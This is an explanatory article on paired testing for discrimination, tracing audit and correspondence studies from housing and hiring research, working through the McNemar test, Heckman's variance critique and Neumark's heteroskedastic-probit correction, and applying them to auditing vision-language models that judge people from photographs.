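# Paired testing for discrimination by AI systems that judge people from images

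## How a paired test works and how AI systems come to judge people from images

A paired test is an experiment for detecting discrimination. It presents a decision-maker, such as a landlord or an employer, with two applicants who are alike in everything but one protected trait, and compares how they are treated. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids people to use as a basis for certain decisions. Activists in the United States were sending matched pairs of applicants to landlords by the 1950s, and government agencies and social scientists later used the same idea in national surveys of housing and hiring. Researchers now also run paired tests on AI models, including models that take a photograph or video of a person and return a rating, a choice between two candidates or a suggested salary.

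Researchers use paired tests because the more obvious methods work badly. Interviews and questionnaires are a poor guide because people who discriminate illegally have good reason not to admit it. Using ordinary records, a statistician can compare the outcomes of Black and White home buyers and adjust for income and education, but any remaining gap may come from something the records omit. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, gives the example of a buyer's opening request, which strongly affects how an agent responds but is rarely recorded in market data. In a paired test, both applicants make the same request, written by the researcher.

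### Live testers and written applications

Ross describes a paired housing test in which two testers of similar age and appearance, one White and one from a minority, receive the same assigned income and family status and ask the same agency about the same apartment. Each records the visit separately, and a third person later compares the two accounts. A paired test with live people is an audit study. In a correspondence experiment, the researcher instead sends fictitious written applications and signals each applicant's group through a cue, such as a name. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, calls both forms audits, while Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in the supplement to *Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities*, use "correspondence experiment" only for the written kind.

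According to Gaddis, the earliest sizable published audit study took place in England in the late 1960s. W. W. Daniel's team doubted that interviews would be accurate, so they sent out trios of applicants, usually a White English person, a White immigrant and a Black applicant, to seek jobs, housing and services. The first correspondence experiment followed in 1969, also in Britain. Its two researchers sent 256 applications to 128 white-collar vacancies and took care over details as small as the handwriting.

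The US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for a national study in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas (Turner and James, 2015, *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*). Agents then often told Black homeseekers that nothing was available. By the 2012 round, minority testers were about as likely as White ones to get an appointment and hear of at least one home, but agents told them about and showed them fewer homes. Lawyers also used paired tests as evidence, and the Supreme Court ruled that some testers could sue in their own name. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, applied the method to hiring in 1989 and 1990. Written applications became more common than live testers in the 2000s, once employers and landlords moved online.

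Live testers can report details that a test by letter would miss, such as how long an interview lasted. But the testers in a pair are two different people, and the economist James Heckman argued that even careful matching leaves room for error. A test of an AI model normally takes the written form, because the whole application is a file. It can also be very large. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, gave each model 2,160 pairs of pictures for a single question and sent every pair twice.

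### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends 500 matched pairs of applications to a hiring system. Each application carries a photograph, and in every pair one applicant presents as White and the other as Black. The system either invites an applicant to interview or does not. The invented results are these:

| | Black-presenting applicant invited | Black-presenting applicant not invited |
|---|---|---|
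| **White-presenting applicant invited** | 180 | 50 |
| **White-presenting applicant not invited** | 30 | 240 |

White-presenting applicants received 180 + 50 = 230 invitations, a rate of 46%. Black-presenting applicants received 180 + 30 = 210, or 42%. The net gap is the share of pairs in which only the first member succeeds minus the share in which only the second does:

50/500 − 30/500 = 10% − 6% = 4 percentage points.

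It equals the difference between the two invitation rates, since the 180 pairs with two invitations add the same amount to each rate. Presenting as Black reduced invitations by four per hundred applications.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two members get different answers, in whichever direction:

(50 + 30)/500 = 16%.

If the 80 split pairs had divided 40 to 40, the net gap would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 16%. That could mean that the system answers partly at random. It could also mean that the system favours White applicants for some jobs and Black applicants for others, which the net gap would not show.

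Could luck alone produce a split of 50 to 30? The 420 pairs in which both members got the same answer are silent on which group does better, so the standard procedure, which MedCalc's *McNemar Test* sets out, uses only the split pairs. If race made no difference, each split pair would be a fair coin toss. Eighty tosses give 40 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √80/2, or about 4.47. The observed 50 lies 10 above the average, which is 2.24 standard deviations. The usual formula reaches the same figure in one step:

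z = (50 − 30)/√80 = 20/8.94 ≈ 2.24.

A fair coin gives a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in forty. Most researchers would call that statistically significant. The size of the gap is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points. A large z also doesn't establish that race caused the gap. If the White-presenting photographs were also sharper, sharpness would be a confound, something that changes along with the cue and could itself explain the difference.

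The result of this calculation depends heavily on pairing. If the same 1,000 applications had been sent as two unrelated groups of 500, with the same 46% and 42% invited, z would have been only about 1.27, a result that chance produces one time in five. Ross explains that two matched applicants usually get the same answer, so a consistent difference between them stands out. The share of agreeing pairs therefore matters when a researcher decides how many pairs to send, as *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* points out, even though those pairs drop out of the formula.

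Housing researchers call the 10% of pairs in which only the White-presenting applicant succeeded the gross measure. Neither it nor the flip rate is the frequency of discrimination, because both include differences that arise by chance. Ross reports that in the 1989 national housing study, the gross measure for Black and White renters asking whether an advertised unit was available was 17.2%, while the net gap was 5.5 points, so the Black tester did better in nearly 12% of tests. Many such cases are accidents, as when somebody rents the apartment between the two visits. The net gap corrects for accidents by subtracting these cases from the gross measure, but it can subtract too much. If an agent declines to show a White tester a home in a minority neighbourhood because the tester is White, the net gap subtracts that test as if it were chance and understates discrimination.

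One remedy is to send three testers, two of them of the same race, since race cannot explain a difference between those two. Turner and James report that a small trial of this kind in the 2000 housing study suggested that most or all of the treatment favouring minority testers was random. With an AI model, the equivalent check costs almost nothing. The researcher sends exactly the same input again and counts how often the answer changes, which is called the noise floor.

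### What kind of discrimination a gap reveals

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying to everyone a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. A paired test can provide evidence of disparate treatment. Ross notes that it cannot detect disparate impact because a uniform rule treats both members of the pair alike.

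Suppose an interview-scoring system gives extra points for a tidy home office in the background. In a well-made pair, both applicants sit in front of the same room, so both get the points and the net gap is zero. Real applicants from a poorer group might still lose out heavily. To find out, an investigator needs selection rates for actual applicants in each group, and then needs to determine whether the system measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) considers this the lasting question for any screening device. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment rules in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

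On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's rules are unconstitutional where they allow liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects alone, without regard to the employer's likely intent. The opinion did not abolish such liability (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and private plaintiffs can still bring these claims under Title VII (New England Biz Law Update, 2026). But federal enforcement is moving toward intentional discrimination, which makes evidence of unequal treatment more valuable. Unequal treatment by software that an employer merely bought is still weak evidence of the employer's intent.

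Economists also distinguish discrimination by its motive. An employer who turns away Black applicants out of dislike is practicing taste-based discrimination. Another employer may feel no dislike but use race to guess at something the application leaves out, such as how long the person will stay, which is called statistical discrimination. Both are disparate treatment, since both employers treat individuals worse because of race. Either motive can produce the same gap in a paired test, so the test alone cannot distinguish them.

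Statistical discrimination has a close counterpart in AI models, though discrimination out of dislike is hard to define for them. A model trained on text and pictures picks up associations between groups and incomes. Chen and colleagues ask models to pick the salary bracket of a person in a photograph, and a lower answer for a Black face might reproduce a real difference in average pay. They also ask models what salary to recommend for a person with a given biography, and there the same association would lead a model to recommend less for a Black person with the same record.

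### From photograph to answer

The models in these experiments are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Designs differ, but the common one works roughly like this:

1. The software cuts the picture into small squares, and a part of the model called the image encoder turns them into lists of numbers that capture shapes, colours and, after training on many pictures, recognisable things such as a smile or a uniform.
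2. A connecting layer converts those lists into the numerical form the model uses for words. The picture and the written instruction now form one sequence.
3. The language model calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

When a model scores a person, it generates a digit that is the most likely continuation of the prompt, or one of the likely ones. When it chooses between two candidates, its answer may be a single letter, A or B. It generates refusals in the same way. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a question about a stranger's character or earnings can trigger a refusal.

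The language model receives the face, the collar, the lighting and the wall behind together as numbers, with nothing separating the face from the rest. Skin colour can therefore affect a score even when the instruction never mentions race, and so can anything that varies with skin colour in the test pictures. Scores can also vary by chance, because many services select the next fragment partly at random in the third step. In a study of written applications, Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's ratings of the same applicant varied by around 0.5 points on a five-point scale between runs.

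Refusals make a paired test harder to score. Chen and colleagues showed five models pairs of pictures and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared more educated and which a user would feel more comfortable approaching. They ran each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model picked the same person twice. This rule removed 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the models refused outright. If a model refuses more often when one group is in the picture, discarding refusals removes part of the difference the test is meant to measure. The researchers checked for this and found that the share of comparisons kept was similar for men and women and varied modestly by race, with larger differences on the question about whom to approach.

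### Where AI systems judge applicants

Recorded interviews are the best-documented setting. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States and drew 3,296 applications. They had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool that most Fortune 100 companies use score 1,019 interviews. The tool rated women and underrepresented minorities higher than the recruiters did. The applicants were real people who differed in many ways, so this was not a paired test, and the disagreement between the tool and the recruiters does not show which of them was fair.

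Software that scores a video does not necessarily judge the picture. The tool in that experiment also scored audio-only interviews. HireVue, a large American seller of interview software, once included facial expressions in its scores and then dropped them. The company said, in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". An undated column, *How HireVue Uses AI to Help Employers Evaluate the Skills*, describes a system that scores only the language of the answers. A paired test that changed only the face should find no gap in such a system, apart from noise.

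*Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, examined two recruitment products: Manatal, which collects public social media data to build profiles of applicants, and Talenteria, which offers AI video interviews. The report documents the collection of social media data, but its scoring experiment used CVs, so it doesn't establish that either product rates people's pictures. In the experiment, identical CVs received different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

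The evidence on photographs that accompany an application concerns what models can do. Chen and colleagues say that vision-language models are increasingly used to judge individuals, but their own data come from a laboratory benchmark. In *Blinded by Context* (2025), Kim, Ryu and colleagues added generated pictures in the style of social media posts to fictitious résumés and asked general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, to rate the applicants' competence. Irrelevant pictures shifted the ratings more than irrelevant text did, and the researchers found similar effects with five-second clips made to resemble interviews. An employer could do the same by giving an ordinary commercial model a résumé, a picture and a written request for a score.

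## The hiring audits of the early 1990s and Heckman's objection

The Urban Institute sent live applicants to real employers in its hiring audits, which drew the hardest criticism paired testing has faced. James Heckman argued that even a perfectly matched pair can show a gap when an employer holds both groups to the same standard, and can show no gap when the employer holds them to different standards. His argument also applies to written applications, so anyone who tests an AI model has to address it.

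### Ten pairs of students

One early audit was a joint project with GAO, the investigative office of Congress. Pairs of testers applied to 360 employers in two cities. One member of each pair was Hispanic, with a foreign accent and what GAO called a foreign appearance, and the other was an Anglo with no foreign accent.

The better-known audit compared young Black and White men. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias* (1991), the institute recruited ten pairs of male students from universities around Chicago and Washington and sent them to apply for 476 entry-level jobs advertised in newspapers. The two men in a pair were nearly identical in age, experience, education, physique and language skills. The National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* (2004) describes the usual routine for such audits. Researchers train both testers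 to act alike and give them equivalent application documents, sometimes with small variations so that the employer won't notice a duplicate. They also choose at random which tester goes first.

The White tester advanced further in the hiring process in 20% of the audits and the Black tester in 7%. Black testers met rude or otherwise unfavourable treatment in half of their applications, compared with 27% for White testers. The bias was stronger in sales and service jobs that involved meeting the public than in stockroom and loading dock jobs. The newspaper also wrote that 15% of the White applicants and 5% of the Black applicants received job offers, but those figures match the shares of audits in which only one of the two men got an offer. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, printed the full counts, along with those of a similar Denver study by other researchers.

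| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the White tester | Only the Black tester | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 5.1 points |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 13.3 points |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 | −3.4 points |

In Chicago and Washington together, White testers received offers in 127 of 438 audits (29.0%) and Black testers in 85 (19.4%). White testers' offer rate was about one and a half times as high, and the net gap of 9.6 points is large. The ratio was nearly three to one only among the 88 split pairs, in which one tester received an offer and the other didn't. Those pairs favored the White tester 65 to 23, which gives z = 42/√88 ≈ 4.5.

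That z overstates the evidence, because it treats the 438 audits as independent when the same twenty men carried them out. A more cautious count treats each pair of men as one observation. The White man came out ahead in nine of the ten pairs. If each pair were equally likely to favor either man, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in 47. The result still holds, but with much less certainty than 438 audits would suggest.

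Researchers disagreed sharply about what these numbers meant. *Auditing for discrimination*, a notice from the Institute for Research on Poverty, summarized the early hiring audits as evidence that Black applicants for entry-level jobs might face discrimination about a third of the time. Heckman stressed that employers had treated the two testers identically in about 86% of the Chicago and Denver audits, and wrote that "only a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in the data. But in most of those cases the employer hired neither man, which reveals little about how the employer would choose between them. In the 150 Chicago and Washington audits that produced at least one offer, only the White tester got an offer in 43% and only the Black tester did in 15%.

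### What live testers bring with them

Heckman's first full critique, a 1993 chapter with Peter Siegelman, was partly about the testers. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, recounts that the Urban Institute had told them during training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". A Black tester who expects to be rejected may unknowingly act stiffer in the interview and so cause the rejection.

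Siegelman and Ian Ayres later ran an audit that avoided this. They sent 38 testers to bargain for new cars at 153 Chicago-area dealerships, without telling them that the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer. The National Academies report that dealers' opening offers averaged about $1,000 over cost for White men and $1,935 for Black men. Final offers were lower, but dealers still asked Black men for $1,100 more than White men. Testers' expectations therefore cannot explain every gap found in live audits, but they could still explain part of the gap in hiring, where an interviewer judges the applicant's manner.

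Researchers can match testers only on traits they have thought of. Suppose an employer cares a great deal about experience and slightly about a firm handshake. Among ordinary applicants, experience decides most cases. But when a researcher gives both testers the same experience, the handshake may decide who gets the job if there is only one vacancy. Careful matching can therefore increase the influence of unmatched traits.

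In one of the five Denver pairs, the Black tester alone got the job ten times and the White tester alone never did. In the other four pairs combined, the White tester alone got the job seven times and the Black tester alone twice. That one pair reversed the result for the whole city. Race cannot easily explain why it differed so much from the others, but some trait of the two men could, or the employers they happened to visit.

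The statistician Susan Murphy replied that unmatched traits do not bias the results on average if they are distributed alike in both groups and the testers are representative. This is fair in principle, but with ten pairs, one unusual tester can strongly affect the result, and researchers cannot check the distribution of a trait they have not thought of. Correspondence experiments largely remove the problem because employers judge a written application without meeting the applicant.

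Heckman also objected that audits measure discrimination at the average firm. In his view, the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm, the last one that has to hire Black workers for all of them to find jobs. Suppose four employers in ten refuse Black applicants and the other six ignore race. An audit of all ten will record a great deal of discrimination, but if the six have enough vacancies and Black workers learn to apply there, they might lose very little in pay and employment.

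The housing economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger answered that having to avoid certain employers or landlords is itself an effect of discrimination, and that figures based only on the places people apply to would miss it. Heckman's quantity is the right one for estimating how much Black workers lose in wages, but a study of how many employers break the law should look at the average firm.

### How equal treatment can produce a gap

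Heckman and Siegelman's hardest objection applies even if the applications are identical, no tester can influence the outcome, and employers believe that the two groups are equally good on average. A gap between the groups can still appear, because employers hire based on whether an applicant meets a threshold.

Let X be the quality shown in the application and β the weight the employer gives to each unit of it. Let U stand for the unobservables, the qualities that matter to the employer but that the application does not show. The employer invites the applicant if the total exceeds a bar, c:

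βX + U > c, or equivalently U > c − βX.

Suppose U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero in both groups and a standard deviation of σ. Dividing both sides by σ puts U on the standard scale, so the chance of an invitation is

1 − Φ((c − βX)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Race appears nowhere in the rule. But if σ differs between the groups, so does the chance of an invitation.

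If the bar is one unit above the shown quality, the chance of clearing it is 1 − Φ(1), or 15.9%, for a group with σ = 1 and 1 − Φ(0.8), or 21.2%, for a group with σ = 1.25. The gap is 5.3 points, although the application, average and bar are the same for both groups. If the bar is one unit below the shown quality, the chances are 84.1% and 78.8%, so the gap favors the group with σ = 1 instead.

| Position of the bar | Invited, σ = 1 | Invited, σ = 1.25 | Advantage of the group with more spread |
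|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units above shown quality | 2.3% | 5.5% | +3.2 points |
| 1 unit above | 15.9% | 21.2% | +5.3 points |
| Equal to shown quality | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 unit below | 84.1% | 78.8% | −5.3 points |
| 2 units below | 97.7% | 94.5% | −3.2 points |

Large surprises, pleasant or unpleasant, are more common in the group with more spread. Weak applicants from that group are therefore more likely to clear the bar, because they need a pleasant surprise to do so, and strong applicants are less likely to, because only an unpleasant surprise would stop them. Sending more pairs, even ten thousand, would only measure the 5.3 points more precisely.

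The effect can also hide discrimination. If the employer sets a higher bar for the group with more spread, the two differences may cancel, leaving no net gap. The direction of the error depends on which group has more spread and whether the test applications are weak or strong compared with those of the employer's real applicants. Researchers seldom know either. Heckman suggested that weak applications and a wider spread among White applicants would account for the audit results. Some older economic models instead assume a wider spread among Black applicants. If the applications were weak, that would make an audit understate discrimination.

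If the bar and the averages were the same for both groups, the Urban Institute's offer rates of 29.0% for White applicants and 19.4% for Black applicants would put the bar 0.55 standard deviations above the shown quality for White applicants and 0.86 for Black applicants. The spread among White applicants would then have to be about 1.56 times as wide as among Black applicants. That is close to the ratio of 1.5 that Heckman used in his own illustration, so his objection could in principle explain the entire gap, but it is a large difference to assume without evidence.

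Whether such a gap counts as "no discrimination" is debatable. An employer reading two identical files can't see U. If he invites only one applicant because he thinks U varies more within one race, he has used race to judge an individual. Neumark calls this second-moment statistical discrimination (a second moment measures spread) and writes that, to his knowledge, the legal literature has not treated it as discrimination. But the federal rules forbid employers to judge individuals by characteristics generally attributed to their group, and spread seems to be such a characteristic.

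Neumark's stronger reason for setting the effect aside is that the experiment helps create it. Real applicants vary in quality, and the more variable group can lose among strong applicants what it gains among weak ones. A researcher who sends applications of only one quality sees only one row of the table. The net gap still correctly shows whether the cue changed the outcome for those applications, but it is a poor guide to whether the employer values the group less and to how the group's real applicants fare.

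### Neumark's remedy

David Neumark, a labour economist, found a way to estimate the spread of unobserved characteristics from the experiment itself. Researchers vary the qualifications on the applications. In a group with more spread, unobserved characteristics matter more, so each added qualification changes the invitation rate less. They can therefore estimate the ratio of the two groups' spreads by comparing how much the same qualification changes each group's invitation rate.

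Suppose the researcher sends applications at two levels of quality, one unit and half a unit below the bar. The employer invites 15.9% and then 30.9% of group A, and 21.2% and then 34.5% of group B. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Group A moves from −1.0 to −0.5, and group B from −0.8 to −0.4.
2. Divide the movements. Group A moved by 0.5 and group B by 0.4, so group B has 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times the spread.
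3. Undo the effect of the spread. Group B's starting position of −0.8, multiplied by 1.25, is −1.0, exactly where group A started. The employer has applied the same bar to both.

If group B's rates had been 11.5% and 21.2%, its positions would have been −1.2 and −0.8. The ratio of spreads would again be 1.25, but the corrected starting position would be −1.5, half a unit lower than group A's. This would be evidence that the employer marks group B down.

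With real data, researchers estimate all of this at once with a heteroskedastic probit. A probit is a statistical model that links a yes-or-no outcome to a bell curve, and "heteroskedastic" means the curve's width may differ between groups.

The method assumes that a qualification is worth the same to the employer whichever group the applicant belongs to. An employer who discounts Black applicants' degrees violates this assumption, and the probit would attribute the weak response to those degrees to a wide spread instead of to discrimination. Neumark offers a partial check. If spread is the only reason the groups respond differently, the ratio of their responses should be the same for a degree, a year of experience and a computer course. The check would miss an employer who discounts every credential by the same proportion. In one set of simulations that violated the assumption, the method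 still found no discrimination where there was none, and where there was some, it estimated the direction correctly but not the size.

### Ten experiments re-analysed

Few experiments had varied the applicants' qualifications, because researchers usually wanted all applicants to be equally qualified. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich found ten experiments that did vary them, six on jobs and four on rented housing, and obtained the original data. All ten had reported discrimination. The job experiments produced thirteen estimates, including one from the 2004 American experiment with Black- and White-sounding names. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the named group did worse than its comparison group.

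| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap (standard error) | Spread relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish names, Belgium: any positive reply | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Turkish names, Belgium: immediate interview | −5.6 | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Lesbians, Cyprus | −41.1 | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
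| Malays, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian, Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Chinese with English first names, Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Black-sounding names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

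Only six of the thirteen corrected estimates still count as evidence of discrimination, and the American estimate is significant only by a lenient standard. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence from job experiments is weaker than it looks.

The other seven failed for different reasons. The Pakistani and Greek estimates did not shrink, but they lost significance because the correction has to estimate more from the same data, which makes the results less precise. The corrected Malaysian estimate is hard to believe because it requires the spread among Malay applicants to be about a ninth of that among Chinese applicants. The remaining four estimates moved to around zero or past it, and two of them come from the same Belgian experiment.

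Heckman's explanation of the Urban Institute audits requires more spread among White applicants. The names data in the American row instead suggest about a quarter more spread among applicants with Black-sounding names, which implies that the original three-point gap was too small. The estimate is imprecise and comes from written applications a decade later, so it can't settle what happened in 1990, but it weakens the case for attributing the gap in the audits to spread.

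General theories about which group varies more are unreliable. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, expected older men to vary more than younger men because differences in skill accumulate over a career. They compared applicants in their mid-sixties with applicants of about thirty. For retail jobs, they estimated that the older men varied less, and the correction reduced the gap from 4.4 points to half a point. For security jobs, they estimated that the older men varied more, and the correction increased the gap from 2.8 points to 5.8.

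In housing, by contrast, all seven estimates survived the correction. The original gaps ranged from 9.0 to 17.1 points and the corrected ones from 7.4 to 18.2, and in most cases the two figures were almost the same. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether the tenant can pay, which a short message can convey. An employer is starting a long relationship, and much of what matters in it never appears in an application. If they are right, the objection is strongest where the decision-maker has to guess most, and rating someone's competence from a photograph takes a lot of guessing.

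### When the decision-maker is a model

Heckman and Neumark wrote about human employers. Neither tested their arguments on AI models, so applying them there is an inference from their equations.

The objections to live testers mostly do not apply when the test uses files. No tester's expectations about an interview can affect the result, and two text files can be matched exactly. But photographs of two different people raise the same matching problem as live testers. The photographs will differ in expression, age, clothing and light, and researchers can match only the traits they think of.

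The average-firm objection is weaker here for a different reason. Black workers can avoid a biased employer only if other employers judge them differently. When many employers, perhaps including both the average firm and the marginal firm, buy the same screening model, an applicant it marks down will be marked down by all of them.

The argument about spread arises because a human employer answers yes or no. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler when outcomes fall on a continuous scale, such as the price a dealer quotes for a car. Many models can output a score. If the score rises at a constant rate with perceived quality, and the unobservables have the same average in both groups, they add the same amount to each group's average score, whatever their spread. The difference between the average scores is then the amount by which the model marks one group down. This calculation involves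 no hiring threshold and doesn't assume that the unobservables follow a bell curve.

If a researcher asks a model for the probability that a candidate will prove satisfactory, the score again depends on a bar, and therefore on spread. A scale that stops at ten has a similar effect for strong candidates because it caps their scores.

Researchers can measure part of a model's σ, which they cannot do for a human employer. Neumark points out that an employer who sees only the application should always reach the same decision on the same file, so he has to add some randomness to his equations to explain why employers differ. A model that selects its words partly at random already has this randomness, and a researcher can measure it by submitting one application a hundred times and recording how widely the scores vary.

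Suppose a model's scores for a given application average 3.0 for both groups, and the employer interviews anyone who scores above 3.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one group and 0.625 for the other, the interview rates are 15.9% and 21.2%, as in Heckman's case. Averaging repeated runs would remove this gap from the test results, but applicants whom the employer scores only once would still face it, so a careful researcher reports both the average and the variation for each group.

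What a score does not remove is the possibility that the model trusts the same evidence differently depending on the group. Consider a system trained to predict job performance from past records, in which test results were a good guide for group A and a poor one for group B. A sensible predictor would rely on the test less for group B and stay closer to the average:

predicted quality = average + r × (shown quality − average),

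where r is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the evidence can be trusted. Let r be 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, with the same average for both. An applicant two units above the average gets a prediction 1.6 units above it if he belongs to group A, and 1.0 if he belongs to group B. Two units below the average, the predictions are −1.6 and −1.0, and group B is ahead. A paired test that used only strong applications would show bias against group B, one that used only weak applications would show bias in its favour, and one that used average applications would find nothing.

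Neumark's correction doesn't suit this model because it assumes that evidence counts equally for both groups. It would treat group B's flatter response as a wider spread and adjust for a spread that doesn't exist. But the researcher no longer needs the assumption, because it is easy to send applications at ten or twenty levels of quality and plot the scores for each group. The plot shows whether the two lines are parallel and, if they are not, where they cross. If they are parallel, one figure describes the gap; otherwise the researcher has to report the gap at each level of quality.

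An employer checking its own software can go further and test it on past applications, changing only the cue in each. Neumark and Rich observe that bias from unequal spread would disappear if the test applications had the same range of quality as the real ones. Matching that range is nearly impossible for researchers testing human employers, because they do not know who else applied.

An outside researcher usually does not have them, and a commercial product may return only "invite" or "reject". The researcher then has to vary the qualifications and rely on Neumark's assumptions, much as when testing a human employer. The only remaining advantage is that the researcher can repeat the test to measure the product's noise floor.

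## The 2004 names experiment and what a cue carries with it

Heckman complained that no two live testers are alike in every way that matters to an employer, but two résumés can be. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 paper by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, reported an experiment in which employers could tell an applicant's race only from the name on the résumé. Résumés with White-sounding names received one and a half times as many callbacks as those with Black-sounding names. Other researchers have since copied the design many times, including to test language models that rate job applicants. But a name can also suggest an applicant's class, age or birthplace, so it is hard to say exactly what the employers were responding to.

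### The experiment and its callback rates

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical and customer service jobs. They adapted real résumés from job websites and usually sent four to each employer, two stronger and two weaker. Within each of these pairs, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha, to one résumé and a White-sounding name, such as Emily, to the other. As a result, the same résumé went to different employers under both kinds of name.

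The researchers searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, collecting 30 answers per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as distinctively Black names, although the birth records showed that they were.

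They sent 2,435 résumés under each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, or about 235 against 157. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was as large as the benefit of eight more years of work experience.

Most advertisements (83%) produced no callback for anyone. Among the 220 that did, the employer favoured the White-sounding applicants in 111 cases and the Black-sounding ones in 46, and treated them equally in 63. The 157 cases of unequal treatment give z = (111 − 46)/√157 ≈ 5.2. This is stronger evidence than the Urban Institute's audits provided, because those audits depended on the same twenty men.

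A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for applicants with White-sounding names but by only half a point for those with Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that employers with many applications may stop reading one when they see a Black-sounding name. If so, these data violate the main assumption of Neumark's correction.

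### A larger experiment finds large differences between firms

Bertrand and Mullainathan could learn little about any single employer, because each received at most a few résumés per advertisement. Kline, Rose and Walters tested the same companies repeatedly in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large firms, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Each job was to receive four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in each pair.

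Firms contacted about 25% of the White-named applicants and 23% of the Black-named ones within 30 days. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. In the 2004 experiment, the gap was 3.2 points, or 50%. The absolute gaps are much closer than the relative ones because these firms contacted a far larger share of applicants overall.

After the researchers removed the variation due to chance, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule that led them to expect about one mistake among the 23.

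The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An average across several AI models could also hide opposing biases.

Kline and colleagues found that the gap varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. Gaps were much smaller at firms where the callbacks came from a few central telephone numbers, which suggests that the way a company organises its hiring matters.

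### What people infer from a name

A name can fail as a cue because people do not recognise the race it is meant to suggest. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people online what race they associated with a series of names. When shown no last name, they read Black first names as Black 75% of the time. Adding a typically Black last name raised this to 82.5%, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5%.

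The mother's education made a larger difference. DaQuan and Jabari are about equally common among Black children in New York's birth records, where some 92% of boys with either name have Black mothers. But only 13% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'. Across all the Black names, respondents recognised 91.8% of those favoured by the least educated mothers and 59.5% of those favoured by the most educated.

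Anyone choosing names faces a dilemma, because names that more employers recognise as Black measure the response to race more fully but are also more likely to suggest a poor family. Suppose employers who recognise an applicant as Black call back five percentage points less often, and all the others treat the applicant as White. A name that 60% of employers recognise as Black will produce a gap of three points, and one that 90% recognise will produce a gap of four and a half, but class could explain some of the larger gap.

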